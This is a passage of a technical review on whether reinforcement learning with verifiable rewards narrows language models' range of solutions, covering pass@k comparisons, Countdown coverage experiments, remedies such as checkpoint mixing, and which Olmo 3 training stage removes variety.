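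Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this crossing in models that other teams had trained with RLVR. For math, they used 7, 14 and 32 billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and an 8 billion-parameter Llama model. The main trained versions had learned through GRPO, with a reward only for correct answers. The six math tests ranged from GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, to the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition. They also tested programming and problems with images, where the starting models had already learned to follow instructions. The models got up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

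With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, but within tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every math test. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and math questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts per problem. Two models trained to do well on the AIME led by nearly 30 percent with one attempt, but their base models still overtook them with more. The pattern was the same on the programming and image tests.

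The results for individual problems resembled the two-problem example. After training, there were more Minerva problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved in almost every attempt, and fewer that it solved in only 10 or 20 percent of attempts. But there were also more that it never solved. On the AIME, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

The loss also grew during training. In a separate run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

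Lower entropy explains only part of this. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, which makes token probabilities more even, until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which is odd because the penalty is supposed to keep the model near its starting point.

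Further training does not always narrow a model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR, as currently used, makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, while imitation can teach it new ones.

A small experiment from 2026 supports this conclusion less firmly than its author suggests. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 30 math problems before and after reward training. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma treated this result as decisive for the setup and cancelled a longer training run. But the fall in pass@64 is a difference of one problem, 19 solved instead of 20, which could be chance. A model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts will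 fail all 64 attempts 27 percent of the time. Qwen3-14B was also not strictly a base model, because its developers had already trained it to reason at length. More usefully, Verma found that the trained model solved none of the ten problems that the starting model had failed to solve.

Verma also measured how much training changed the probability of each token in 32 math answers. Half of the total change occurred at the 5 percent of tokens where the starting model's predictions were most uncertain. This suggests that training mainly settles choices that were uncertain beforehand, although a nearly certain token has little room to become more likely.

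### Why rare successes disappear

If a model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, 85 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Every attempt in such a group earns the same reward, so the group gives GRPO no learning signal. Updates on other problems still change the same parameters, and Todd Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that these updates can wipe out a rare correct answer before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. The rare answer then loses probability to mistakes, rather than to another correct answer as B did in the three-answer example.

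Todd Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Averaged over the three runs, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 25.1 percent and pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3 percent, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. The trained model still scored higher than the base model at pass@64. On MATH500, an easier test, the two models' pass@k curves did not cross.

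Most of the evidence for the explanation comes from a separate set of 3,000 problems, which Todd Zhou sorted by how often the base model solved them. Training lowered pass@256 by 39 percentage points on problems that the base model rarely solved on a given attempt but could usually solve with enough attempts. The size of this loss is uncertain because the paper counts more lost problems in this group (654) than in the whole set (201), so the two counts cannot be on the same scale.

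An intervention also supports the explanation. Todd Zhou trained the model as usual on problems the base model had solved at least once in eight attempts. On the other problems, the training only kept the model close to the base model. This raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH to 73.0 percent and pass@1 to 29.0 percent.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame diversity collapse on training that continues after it has stopped being useful. They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. Between the fifth epoch and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult tests barely changed, from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. One of Todd Zhou's runs shows a similar pattern. Its pass@1 was the same after 300 steps as after 1,000, but its pass@256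 fell from 70.2 to 68.4 percent.

The argument rests on how quickly pass@k reaches its maximum. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is

1 − (7/8)^256

which differs from 1 by about 10^−15. Further practice on that problem can raise pass@1 but has no room to raise pass@256. Only problems without a single success in eight attempts offer any real room. Standard training spends much of its effort elsewhere. In this run, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16 to 64 percent.

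This explains why pass@256 stops rising, but not why it falls. A model that settles on one correct method for a training problem still solves that problem. The drop must therefore come from other problems, which training affects through the shared parameters. Training probably makes the model use its usual approach more often, including on problems where that approach fails. In that case, pass@256 would fall only after the model had narrowed its methods on problems it still solves.

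Yuan and colleagues also argue that there were real gains despite the overall decline. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although a larger number that it had solved became unsolved. Some of these gains could be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row.

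Their other experiment is harder to attribute to chance. They updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Because a wrong answer earned −1, training could still push the model away from its mistakes, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of the method roughly matched the base model at k = 256 on two such tests. On the 2025 AIME, it solved 63.3 percent of the problems (19) against the base model's 53.3 percent (16). The experiments are good evidence that developers can avoid the loss, but weaker evidence that reward training lets a model solve problems the base model could not.

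### Lucky guesses and answer formats

A math test that checks only the final answer also rewards guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. A base model makes more varied mistakes than a trained one, so it may reach more correct answers by accident. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, meant to credit an attempt only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and concludes that RLVR does promote correct reasoning.

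Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. In this small sample, then, the base model solved most of these problems at least once by sound reasoning.

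The programming results are better evidence because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. The crossing appeared in those results too, so guessing cannot be the whole explanation.

Format matters more at k = 1. A base model may work out the right answer but not write it in the form the checker expects, and training corrects this quickly. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always choosing the most likely token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. With random sampling, the base model solved 23.5 percent of them on one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the benefit of short training to format, and finds a modest real gain in reasoning from longer training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the model's internals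 and similarly found that RLVR changed which outputs the model tended to produce, not how it represented arithmetic errors.

However, GSM8K is an easy test, and a model that already solves a problem in a quarter of its attempts does not need a new method. Results like these cannot show how reward training affects performance on problems far beyond the base model's ability.

### Longer training and combined skills

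Several teams have tried to push reward training further. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trains for many more steps than usual. Verma writes that it also uses a wide range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model, so the KL penalty does not tie the policy to its starting point. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL showed longer training could extend the range of problems a model can solve, but that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance stalled or even began to fall.

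Its successor, *BroRL* (2025), uses many more attempts per problem. The paper shows mathematically that correct answers missing from the sample can lose probability during an update, and that this risk shrinks as the sample grows. In its simulations, the total probability of a correct answer never fell when the sample was large.

In the two-problem example, each attempt at the hard problem has a 2 percent chance of finding the solution, so 32 attempts all miss it 52 percent of the time, while 256 attempts all miss it only 0.6 percent of the time. The high miss rate at 32 may be why Yue and colleagues saw only a slight improvement in pass@k when they raised the number of attempts from 8 to 32.

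Reward training might also let a model solve new problems by making familiar steps more reliable. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95 percent, the model will solve the problem in about 36 percent of attempts. None of the steps is new, yet a thousand samples from the base model would almost certainly not have included a solution. For long problems, the distinction between improving old abilities and creating new ones therefore matters much less.

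This calculation assumes that the model already knows which steps to combine. Experiments disagree about whether reward can teach that:

- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. Compared with ordinary reward training, accuracy rose from 40 to 69 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion.
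- *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) taught a small Llama model the component skills first and then rewarded it for combining them. It scored 37 percent on the hardest test of generalization, against 10 percent for a model that had only imitated combined examples.
- *OMEGA* (2025) rewarded models for separate math skills. They often exceeded 69 percent on each skill alone but almost always failed when a problem required both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

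*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a partial explanation. After a model had imitated some two-part examples, reward training extended its ability to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reward training didn't help, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work in which reward alone taught models to combine skills they already had. On balance, reward seems better at strengthening a way of combining skills than at starting one. This fits the account of why rare successes disappear, since a model has to try something before reward can reinforce it.

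### The mathematics results of 2026

All of these experiments used models that are small by current standards, on problems with known answers. In 2026, much larger models trained heavily with reward began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. They include the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

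The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven yielded a result. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing. That is far too little computing to run the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before, though at least one result needed a different procedure. An earlier set of ten results had cost about $2,000 in total to find, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

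These results make it hard to believe that reward training limits a model in practice to what its base model could find by repeated sampling. One of the proofs is 199 pages long. If each step needs even modest luck, a base model would have almost no chance of completing such a proof in any practical number of attempts. But nobody has reported a base model's results on the same problems with the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from reward training and how much from a better base model or from the search.

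That long proof also fits the idea that models advance by combining skills. It showed that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where mathematicians could not previously rule them out. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper proves a new sieve but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

A search can also make up for a narrow policy. It needs only one success, and whoever runs it can assign agents different approaches or give some of them a partial result to build on. The whole system may then explore more widely than the policy would unprompted. Adding agents with the same instructions helps much less. In the two-problem example, the trained model would still average 0.50 after 10,000 attempts.

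Outsiders mostly don't know how much the mathematical systems relied on such a division of labour. OpenAI released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 problems. For the others, readers cannot tell whether the model tried many approaches before one worked or started with the right one.

The proofs are varied. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, credits the papers in the October release with "clever new ideas". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use a technique from Sauer's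 own work, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another. A model that can apply such a specialized technique in unexpected places has a wide repertoire.

But this is variety across problems, and a supervisor who wants alternatives needs different approaches to the same problem. A policy that always attacked a given problem the same way could still produce hundreds of different proofs, because different problems call for different methods. The roughly 3,600 problems without a result don't settle this either, since the model may have lacked the right approach or may have started on it and failed to finish. A direct test would be to have the same model prove one theorem many times, before and after reward training, and count the different proofs.

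## The Countdown experiment: which solutions a trained model stops starting

In the number game Countdown, the player must combine three or four numbers into a target with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number exactly once. For example, one puzzle is to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A computer can list every solution to a puzzle, so researchers can count how many a model misses. They can't do this for proofs of a theorem, because nobody has a complete list of the possible proofs.

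Four numbers allow 24 orders, 64 choices of operators and 5 ways of placing brackets, or 7,680 expressions in all. Zhou and Li wrote a program that finds every expression that reaches the target. A second program, which shares no code with the first, gave the same solutions for all 500 problems they checked.

Solutions that start with the same number and operator belong to the same family. For 4, 5, 7 and 9, the possible openings include 4×, 5−, 7× and 9−. The solutions 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 are both in the 4× family. The 150 test problems have 379 families, an average of about 2.5 per problem.

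### Two training runs

Both runs used a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. Zhou and Li carried out the main run themselves, starting from the base model. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, so it does not need to compare a group of attempts. The model made one attempt at each problem, and Zhou and Li applied no KL penalty.

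The second run, which was already public, comes from *Mini-R1* (Schmid, 2025), which used GRPO to train a version of the model that could already follow instructions. The model made eight attempts per problem and received rewards for the right format and the right answer. Training with β at 0.04 became unstable after about 150 steps, so Schmid lowered the learning rate and cut β to 0.001.

Zhou and Li tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They drew 320 samples per problem from each checkpoint. They used 150 problems for the main run and 135 for the second, after removing 15 that Schmid's model might have seen in training.

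| Run and checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main run, before training | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Main run, step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| Main run, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Main run, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Main run, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| Second run, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| Second run, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

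In the main run, coverage more than tripled over the first 50 steps, then fell by two thirds. Much of the early rise probably came from learning the answer format, because the untrained model wrote fewer than 3 percent of its answers in the required form. Its low coverage is therefore weak evidence of which solutions it could have found. The final model beat the untrained one at both k = 1 and k = 256, so this run does not repeat the crossing that Yue and colleagues found. The loss appears only when the final model is compared with an earlier stage of the same reward training.

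Pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285 between steps 50 and 275, according to Zhou and Li's table. This is less than a sixfold increase, although their text says it was more than fiftyfold. Accuracy had stopped improving by step 150, and over the remaining 125 steps the model lost about a quarter of its coverage.

### Lost problems and lost solutions

Coverage counts an unsolved problem as zero, so the fall from 0.337 to 0.111 reflects both problems the model stopped solving and lower coverage on problems it still solved. The model solved 58 problems at both step 50 and step 275. It solved another 33 only at step 50, and none only at step 275. The published figures imply that the 33 problems it stopped solving account for slightly more than half of the fall.

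The other 58 problems give clear evidence of narrowing. The share of correct attempts rose from 12 to 74 percent, or from about 37 to 236 of the 320 samples. Average coverage fell from 56 to 29 percent, even though the later model had six times as many correct answers in which to show variety. Fewer mistakes cannot explain this drop, because wrong answers don't count toward coverage.

The 33 abandoned problems are harder to interpret. The model failed all of them even with 2,048 attempts each. But in its first 320 attempts at step 275, it never produced an answer the checking program could read for any of them. The test allowed 256 tokens per attempt, compared with 1,024 in training, so the model may sometimes have run out of tokens before finishing an answer.

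Coverage also fell in the second run, and Schmid's notes suggest a possible reason. Up to about step 200, the model reasoned in words about which numbers might be useful. After that, it listed one combination after another until one reached the target. Zhou and Li found that the entropy of the openings in its written reasoning fell from 2.2 to 0.08 nats, so nearly every attempt at a given problem began the same way. A model that always searches in the same order and stops at the first success will return the same solution on every attempt, even if it tries eight expressions each time.

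### Starting a solution and finishing it

Low coverage may reflect a loss of access, execution or both. To tell which, Zhou and Li wrote the opening themselves, restating the problem and adding a line such as "Let me try: 4 *", then let the model continue. For each problem, they chose the one or two families with the most solutions. The table gives the share of attempts in the main run that ended in a valid solution from the chosen family.

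| What the model received | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No opening | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| The first number and operator | 0.113 | 0.212 |
| The whole first calculation, with its result | 0.102 | 0.276 |

Some of the rise from 0.018 to 0.212 was bound to happen because the model no longer had to choose the opening, so two other comparisons are more informative. First, 0.212 is three times the 0.070 expected from picking the remaining steps at random. Second, the model completed the same supplied openings nearly twice as often at step 275 as at step 50, even though its own openings had become less varied. The second run showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with supplied openings raising completion from 0.104 to 0.188 at the last checkpoint.

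Success depended heavily on the size of the problem. At step 275, the model completed the chosen family in only 4.9 percent of attempts on 82 four-number problems, compared with 1.3 percent expected from random choices. Most of the overall success must therefore have come from three-number problems, where little remains to be done after the opening.

Zhou and Li also looked at 28 families that the model had started in at least 5 percent of attempts at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, the later model completed these families 53 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the earlier one. Because there were so few families, the 95 percent range for the later model runs from 35 to 70 percent, but that model could clearly still finish them.

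The late model did much worse on a broader set of 276 families that it never entered, drawn from a separate pool of problems. When given the opening, it completed only 8.7 percent of them. The model therefore seems to have kept the ability to complete solutions it once used regularly, but it generally could not easily complete solutions that never appear in its answers.

Zhou and Li also took 1,530 correct solutions that the program had written out and compared the probability the model gave this text at step 25 and at step 275. Up to the first operator, each token's log-probability fell by 4.50 nats on average, making it about 90 times less likely. After the operator, the average fall was 0.28 nats, making each token about a quarter less likely. Zhou and Li emphasize this sixteenfold difference per token. The total losses for the two parts are 8.5 and 3.1 nats, a ratio of less than three,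 because more tokens follow the operator than precede it. The program's wording may also have been unfamiliar to the model, which could lower the probabilities regardless of the choice of opening.

The same technique suggests that the model could still solve at least some of the 33 abandoned problems. For 32 of them, Zhou and Li took one of the model's failed attempts and added a workable opening at the end. The model then completed a solution from the chosen family 18 percent of the time. When they prompted it to continue without adding any arithmetic, it still solved the problem 12 percent of the time. Thousands of ordinary attempts had all failed, so part of the difficulty must have been something other than the opening, such as stopping too soon.

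Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found a similar gap between how often a model starts an answer with a particular word and how often it then gets the answer right. On grade-school math problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began with its most likely first word 65 percent of the time and with its twentieth most likely about once in 77,000 attempts. When Kim and No forced it to begin with the twentieth, it still got 85.4 percent of its answers right, compared with 87.7 percent for the most likely word. Reward training raised the most likely word's share further. These first words are usually ones like "First" or "Let", which don't commit the model to a method. But even with the first word removed, answers that began with the twentieth word differed from one another in meaning more than ordinary samples did.

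### What brought the missing solutions back

Zhou and Li next tried changes meant to widen the range of answers from the main run's final model. They tested each change on 100 problems, with 64 samples per problem. Without any change, the model had coverage of 0.111 and pass@1 of 0.278.

| Change | Gain in coverage | pass@1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ask for a different valid method | +0.014 | 0.282 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | +0.016 | 0.264 |
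| Force a different first operator | −0.007 | 0.286 |
| Mix in the step-50 model's predictions during reasoning | +0.013 | 0.277 |
| Average layers 20 to 28 with those of the step-50 model | +0.041 | 0.305 |
| Draw half of the samples from the step-50 model | +0.100 | 0.161 |

Asking for a different method had almost no effect, and the 95 percent range for the gain starts at zero. The model was small and had trained on one game with a fixed prompt, so it may never have learned to respond to such a request. The prompt for the second run, which Schmid gives in *Model Card for qwen-2.5-3b-r1-countdown a mini R1 experiments*, also asks for "an equation" and never for several. A larger model with broader training might respond differently.

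Raising the temperature to 1.0 did little more. Kim and No's figures help explain why. Even at a temperature of 2.0, their model's twentieth most likely first word would appear in only 1.4 percent of groups of eight samples. A higher temperature also makes every later token less predictable, including those in the arithmetic.

However, Zhou and Li's conclusion that changes to sampling fail is too strong. In a separate test on all 150 problems, they combined a temperature of 2.0 with a filter that removes very unlikely tokens. Coverage rose from 0.108 to 0.194, while pass@1 fell from 0.284 to 0.238. This gain in coverage is about twice the gain from averaging layers, though the two tests used different numbers of problems and samples. No sampling setting restored coverage to its step 50 level of 0.337.

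If Zhou and Li's explanation is right, changing the model's early reasoning should also work better than changing the prompt. The results only partly support this. Mixing in the older model's predictions during reasoning helped no more than prompting for another method. Forcing a different first operator didn't help at all, although it should have put the model into another family. Zhou and Li argue that an operator alone does not give the model a concrete calculation to continue from.

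Averaging layers worked better. The model processes text through a series of layers, and Zhou and Li set the parameters of layers 20 to 28 to the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. Coverage rose by 37 percent in relative terms, with no sign of lower accuracy. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) had already averaged whole models from early and late in training, and found that this restored most of the lost pass@k and improved pass@1. Their models had lost variety during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward training, so reward training is not the only kind that narrows a model.

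Drawing half of the samples from each checkpoint gave the largest gain, but the step-50 model is usually wrong, so average accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. The drop matters less to someone who can check every answer and keep the correct ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on competition math in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*. They spread 64 attempts over eight checkpoints from the reward training of a 7-billion-parameter model. On three tests, pass@64 was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than with all 64 attempts from the last checkpoint. Both remedies require access to an older copy of the model, which most users do not have.

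In a separate comparison, Zhou and Li spread attempts evenly over all the openings that could lead to a solution. This raised coverage by 0.077 over ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens. It made no difference at step 50, when the model still varied its openings on its own. The method requires a program that can identify in advance which openings work, and such programs rarely exist outside puzzles like Countdown.

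### Larger models and ordinary mathematics

Zhou and Li could not measure coverage on ordinary math problems, so they measured how much a model's first written calculation varied. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with public versions that other researchers had trained with RLVR. The table shows averages over six tests, ranging from GSM8K to the AIME, except in the last column, which covers only correct answers on GSM8K.

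| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation | Entropy, correct GSM8K answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 billion parameters, base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 | 0.894 |
| 7 billion, after RLVR | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 | 0.285 |
| 14 billion parameters, base | 0.377 | 0.774 | 1.207 | 0.970 |
| 14 billion, after RLVR | 0.546 | 0.774 | 0.711 | 0.300 |

Pass@64 hardly changed despite the narrowing. Among correct answers, the entropy of the first calculation fell by more than two thirds in both sizes (last column), so the narrowing affected correct solutions as well as mistakes.

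In one GSM8K problem, for example, the task is to find how many cookies Henry baked last year. This year Henry planned to bake twice as many, baked 15 more than planned, dropped 5 and had 110 left. One can work backwards from 110, adding 5, subtracting 15 and halving the result to get 50, or call last year's number x and solve 2x + 15 − 5 = 110. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, the model never worked backwards in 64 attempts and set up the equation in 53 of them.

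Zhou and Li also gave this trained model first calculations that the base model often used but the trained model never produced in 64 attempts. It then reached a correct answer 85 percent of the time on GSM8K and 71 percent on MATH500. This suggests that the trained model could still use those calculations. But a correct answer does not show that it followed the base model's method, because it could have returned to its usual equation after the given calculation.

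Finishing a solution also becomes harder on longer problems. In a test on 534 four-number Countdown problems, the step-275 model's advantage over the step-50 model in completing a solution shrank as more of the arithmetic remained. An opening that is enough for a three-number puzzle may help little with a long proof.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe a more serious loss. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five versions of RLVR, two of which penalized the model for moving away from its starting point. With every version, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. When they prompted the models for different strategies, they found these "increasingly inaccessible". This need not contradict Zhou and Li. Their model also failed when asked for another method, even though it could complete many solutions once it was given the opening.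 Huang and colleagues may also have studied a later stage of training, when execution breaks down too.

But reward training does not always narrow a model's openings. Zhou and Li examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Reward training raised its pass@1 from 0.701 to 0.766 on GSM8K and from 0.633 to 0.732 on MATH500. The entropy of its first calculation rose slightly on GSM8K and fell slightly on MATH500. Olmo 3 also kept most of its variety.

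## Olmo 3: which stage of training removes the variety

The main Countdown run went straight from a base model to reward training. Most models in everyday use also go through SFT, and often DPO, so their lack of variety could come from any of these stages. An early experiment pointed to reward training. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) started with a 7-billion-parameter SFT model that summarized Reddit posts and trained it further with RLHF. They compared 16 summaries of each post from before and after, and found that RLHF made the summaries better but much more alike in wording and meaning. Surprisingly, a heavier KL penalty made them even more alike. However, the summaries contradicted one another about as often as before, and early tests on following instructions showed no meaningful loss of variety. Because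 the experiment started from the SFT model, it could not show how much variety SFT had already removed.

Finished models also resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical answers. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen gave identical mottos for a social media page.

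Those similarities are less striking than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used the same answers to measure how similar two replies to one request are when they express different ideas. The median was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs exceeded 0.8. A metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief can therefore score as almost the same. Some convergence remains, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. In a new sample of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80 percent used a river. But the river is an ancient metaphor, and nobody has measured how often people would choose it if given the same request.

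### Thirteen versions of one model

To find the stage responsible, researchers need copies of the same model from every stage, which Olmo 3 provides. Karouzos and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter base model and 12 versions descended from it, in three lines:

- **Think** went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. Its SFT data were about 2.3 million examples of written reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
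- **Instruct** started from the Think model after SFT. It then had a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, without reasoning traces, followed by DPO and RLVR.
- **RL-Zero** consists of six models that received only RLVR, applied directly to the base model. Their rewards covered math, code, following instructions, or a general mixture.

Each version of Olmo 3 answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that included math, programming, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues embedded each answer without its reasoning trace and measured semantic variety as the average distance (1 minus cosine similarity) over all 120 pairs of answers. If the 16 answers fell into two kinds, with a distance of 0 within each kind and 0.6 between them, an even split would score 0.32 and a split of 14 to 2 would score 0.14. Averaged over the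 15 tasks, the base model scored 0.32, the final Think model 0.12 and the final Instruct model 0.11.

The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

In the Think line, nearly all of the loss of variety came from a stage that uses no reward. The answers became more similar in meaning but not in wording. In stories, a measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final Think model, while semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97 percent of the time, so the stories were better but more alike.

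### How imitation narrows a model

SFT raises the probability of the example answers, and that probability is highest when the model's mix of answers matches the mix in the examples. Suppose one teacher solves a kind of problem by method A 98 percent of the time and another does so 94 percent of the time. A student that used A half the time before learning equally from both will move towards using it 96 percent of the time, even if no one prefers or rewards A.

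The Instruct line supports this explanation. Because it branched off after the Think model's SFT, it started with only 38 percent of the base model's variety. A second round of SFT raised that to 62 percent, which is the net loss of 38 percent in the table. Variety rose on 13 of the 15 tasks and fell on the other two. SFT therefore removed variety with one set of examples and restored some of it with another. Karouzos and colleagues credit the second set's wider range of sources, but that set also lacked reasoning traces and covered different skills, so the number of teachers may not explain the increase.

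Zhou and Li fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown puzzles, varying only whether it saw one, two, four or eight solutions to each. Its coverage on new puzzles rose steadily, from 0.471 with one solution to 0.766 with eight. Imitation can therefore preserve variety if the examples contain it.

Reward may still have contributed to the loss of variety at SFT. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two teachers, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. If that training narrowed its answers, a model trained to imitate them would also give narrower answers, even without receiving any reward. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure how varied the teachers' answers were, so their results show at which stage Olmo lost its variety but not whether reward was the original cause.

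### Is reward training harmless?

The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's variety, but they also improved very little. On GSM8K, they got between 50 and 61 percent right in one attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for Think. A policy that has changed little will keep most of its variety, so the RL-Zero models may have been under weak optimization pressure. Their results therefore don't establish that reward training does little harm or that imitation is the main problem. When other researchers applied RLVR directly to Qwen base models and accuracy rose substantially, the first calculations became much less varied.

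After longer training on code, one RL-Zero model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 1.6 to 66.5 percent. Its overall variety was slightly higher than the base model's, but variety among its correct programs was much lower (0.071 compared with 0.123), so most of the remaining variety must have come from incorrect programs.

This looks like the narrowing that the overall figure hides, but the evidence is weak. A measure of structural differences among correct programs fell only from 0.590 to 0.576. The same model barely improved on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, going from 23.9 to 25.4 percent, so much of its gain on HumanEval probably came from presenting programs in the right form.

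The best evidence that reward training doesn't always reduce variety comes from the RL-Zero model trained with rewards for following instructions. Its success rate on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey requirements such as a word limit, rose from 45 to 60 percent, and variety among its correct answers rose from 0.333 to 0.371. This kind of reward may reduce variety less than most, because texts with very different content can all meet a word limit.

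By the time RLVR began, the Think model had only 34 percent of the base model's variety left, so RLVR had much less to remove than it did in the Instruct model. On GSM8K, RLVR removed 37 percent of the base model's variety from the Instruct model. Outside SFT, the only larger losses on any task came at DPO. Variety among correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074, while accuracy rose only from 77 to 80 percent. This loss is easy to miss in the average over all 15 tasks, which was 5 percent.

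### Lost mistakes and lost solutions

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. To separate this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety among correct answers alone on six tasks with checkable answers. They report that 83 percent of the drop in variety remained on IFEval, 57 to 64 percent on math, 38 percent on MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval.

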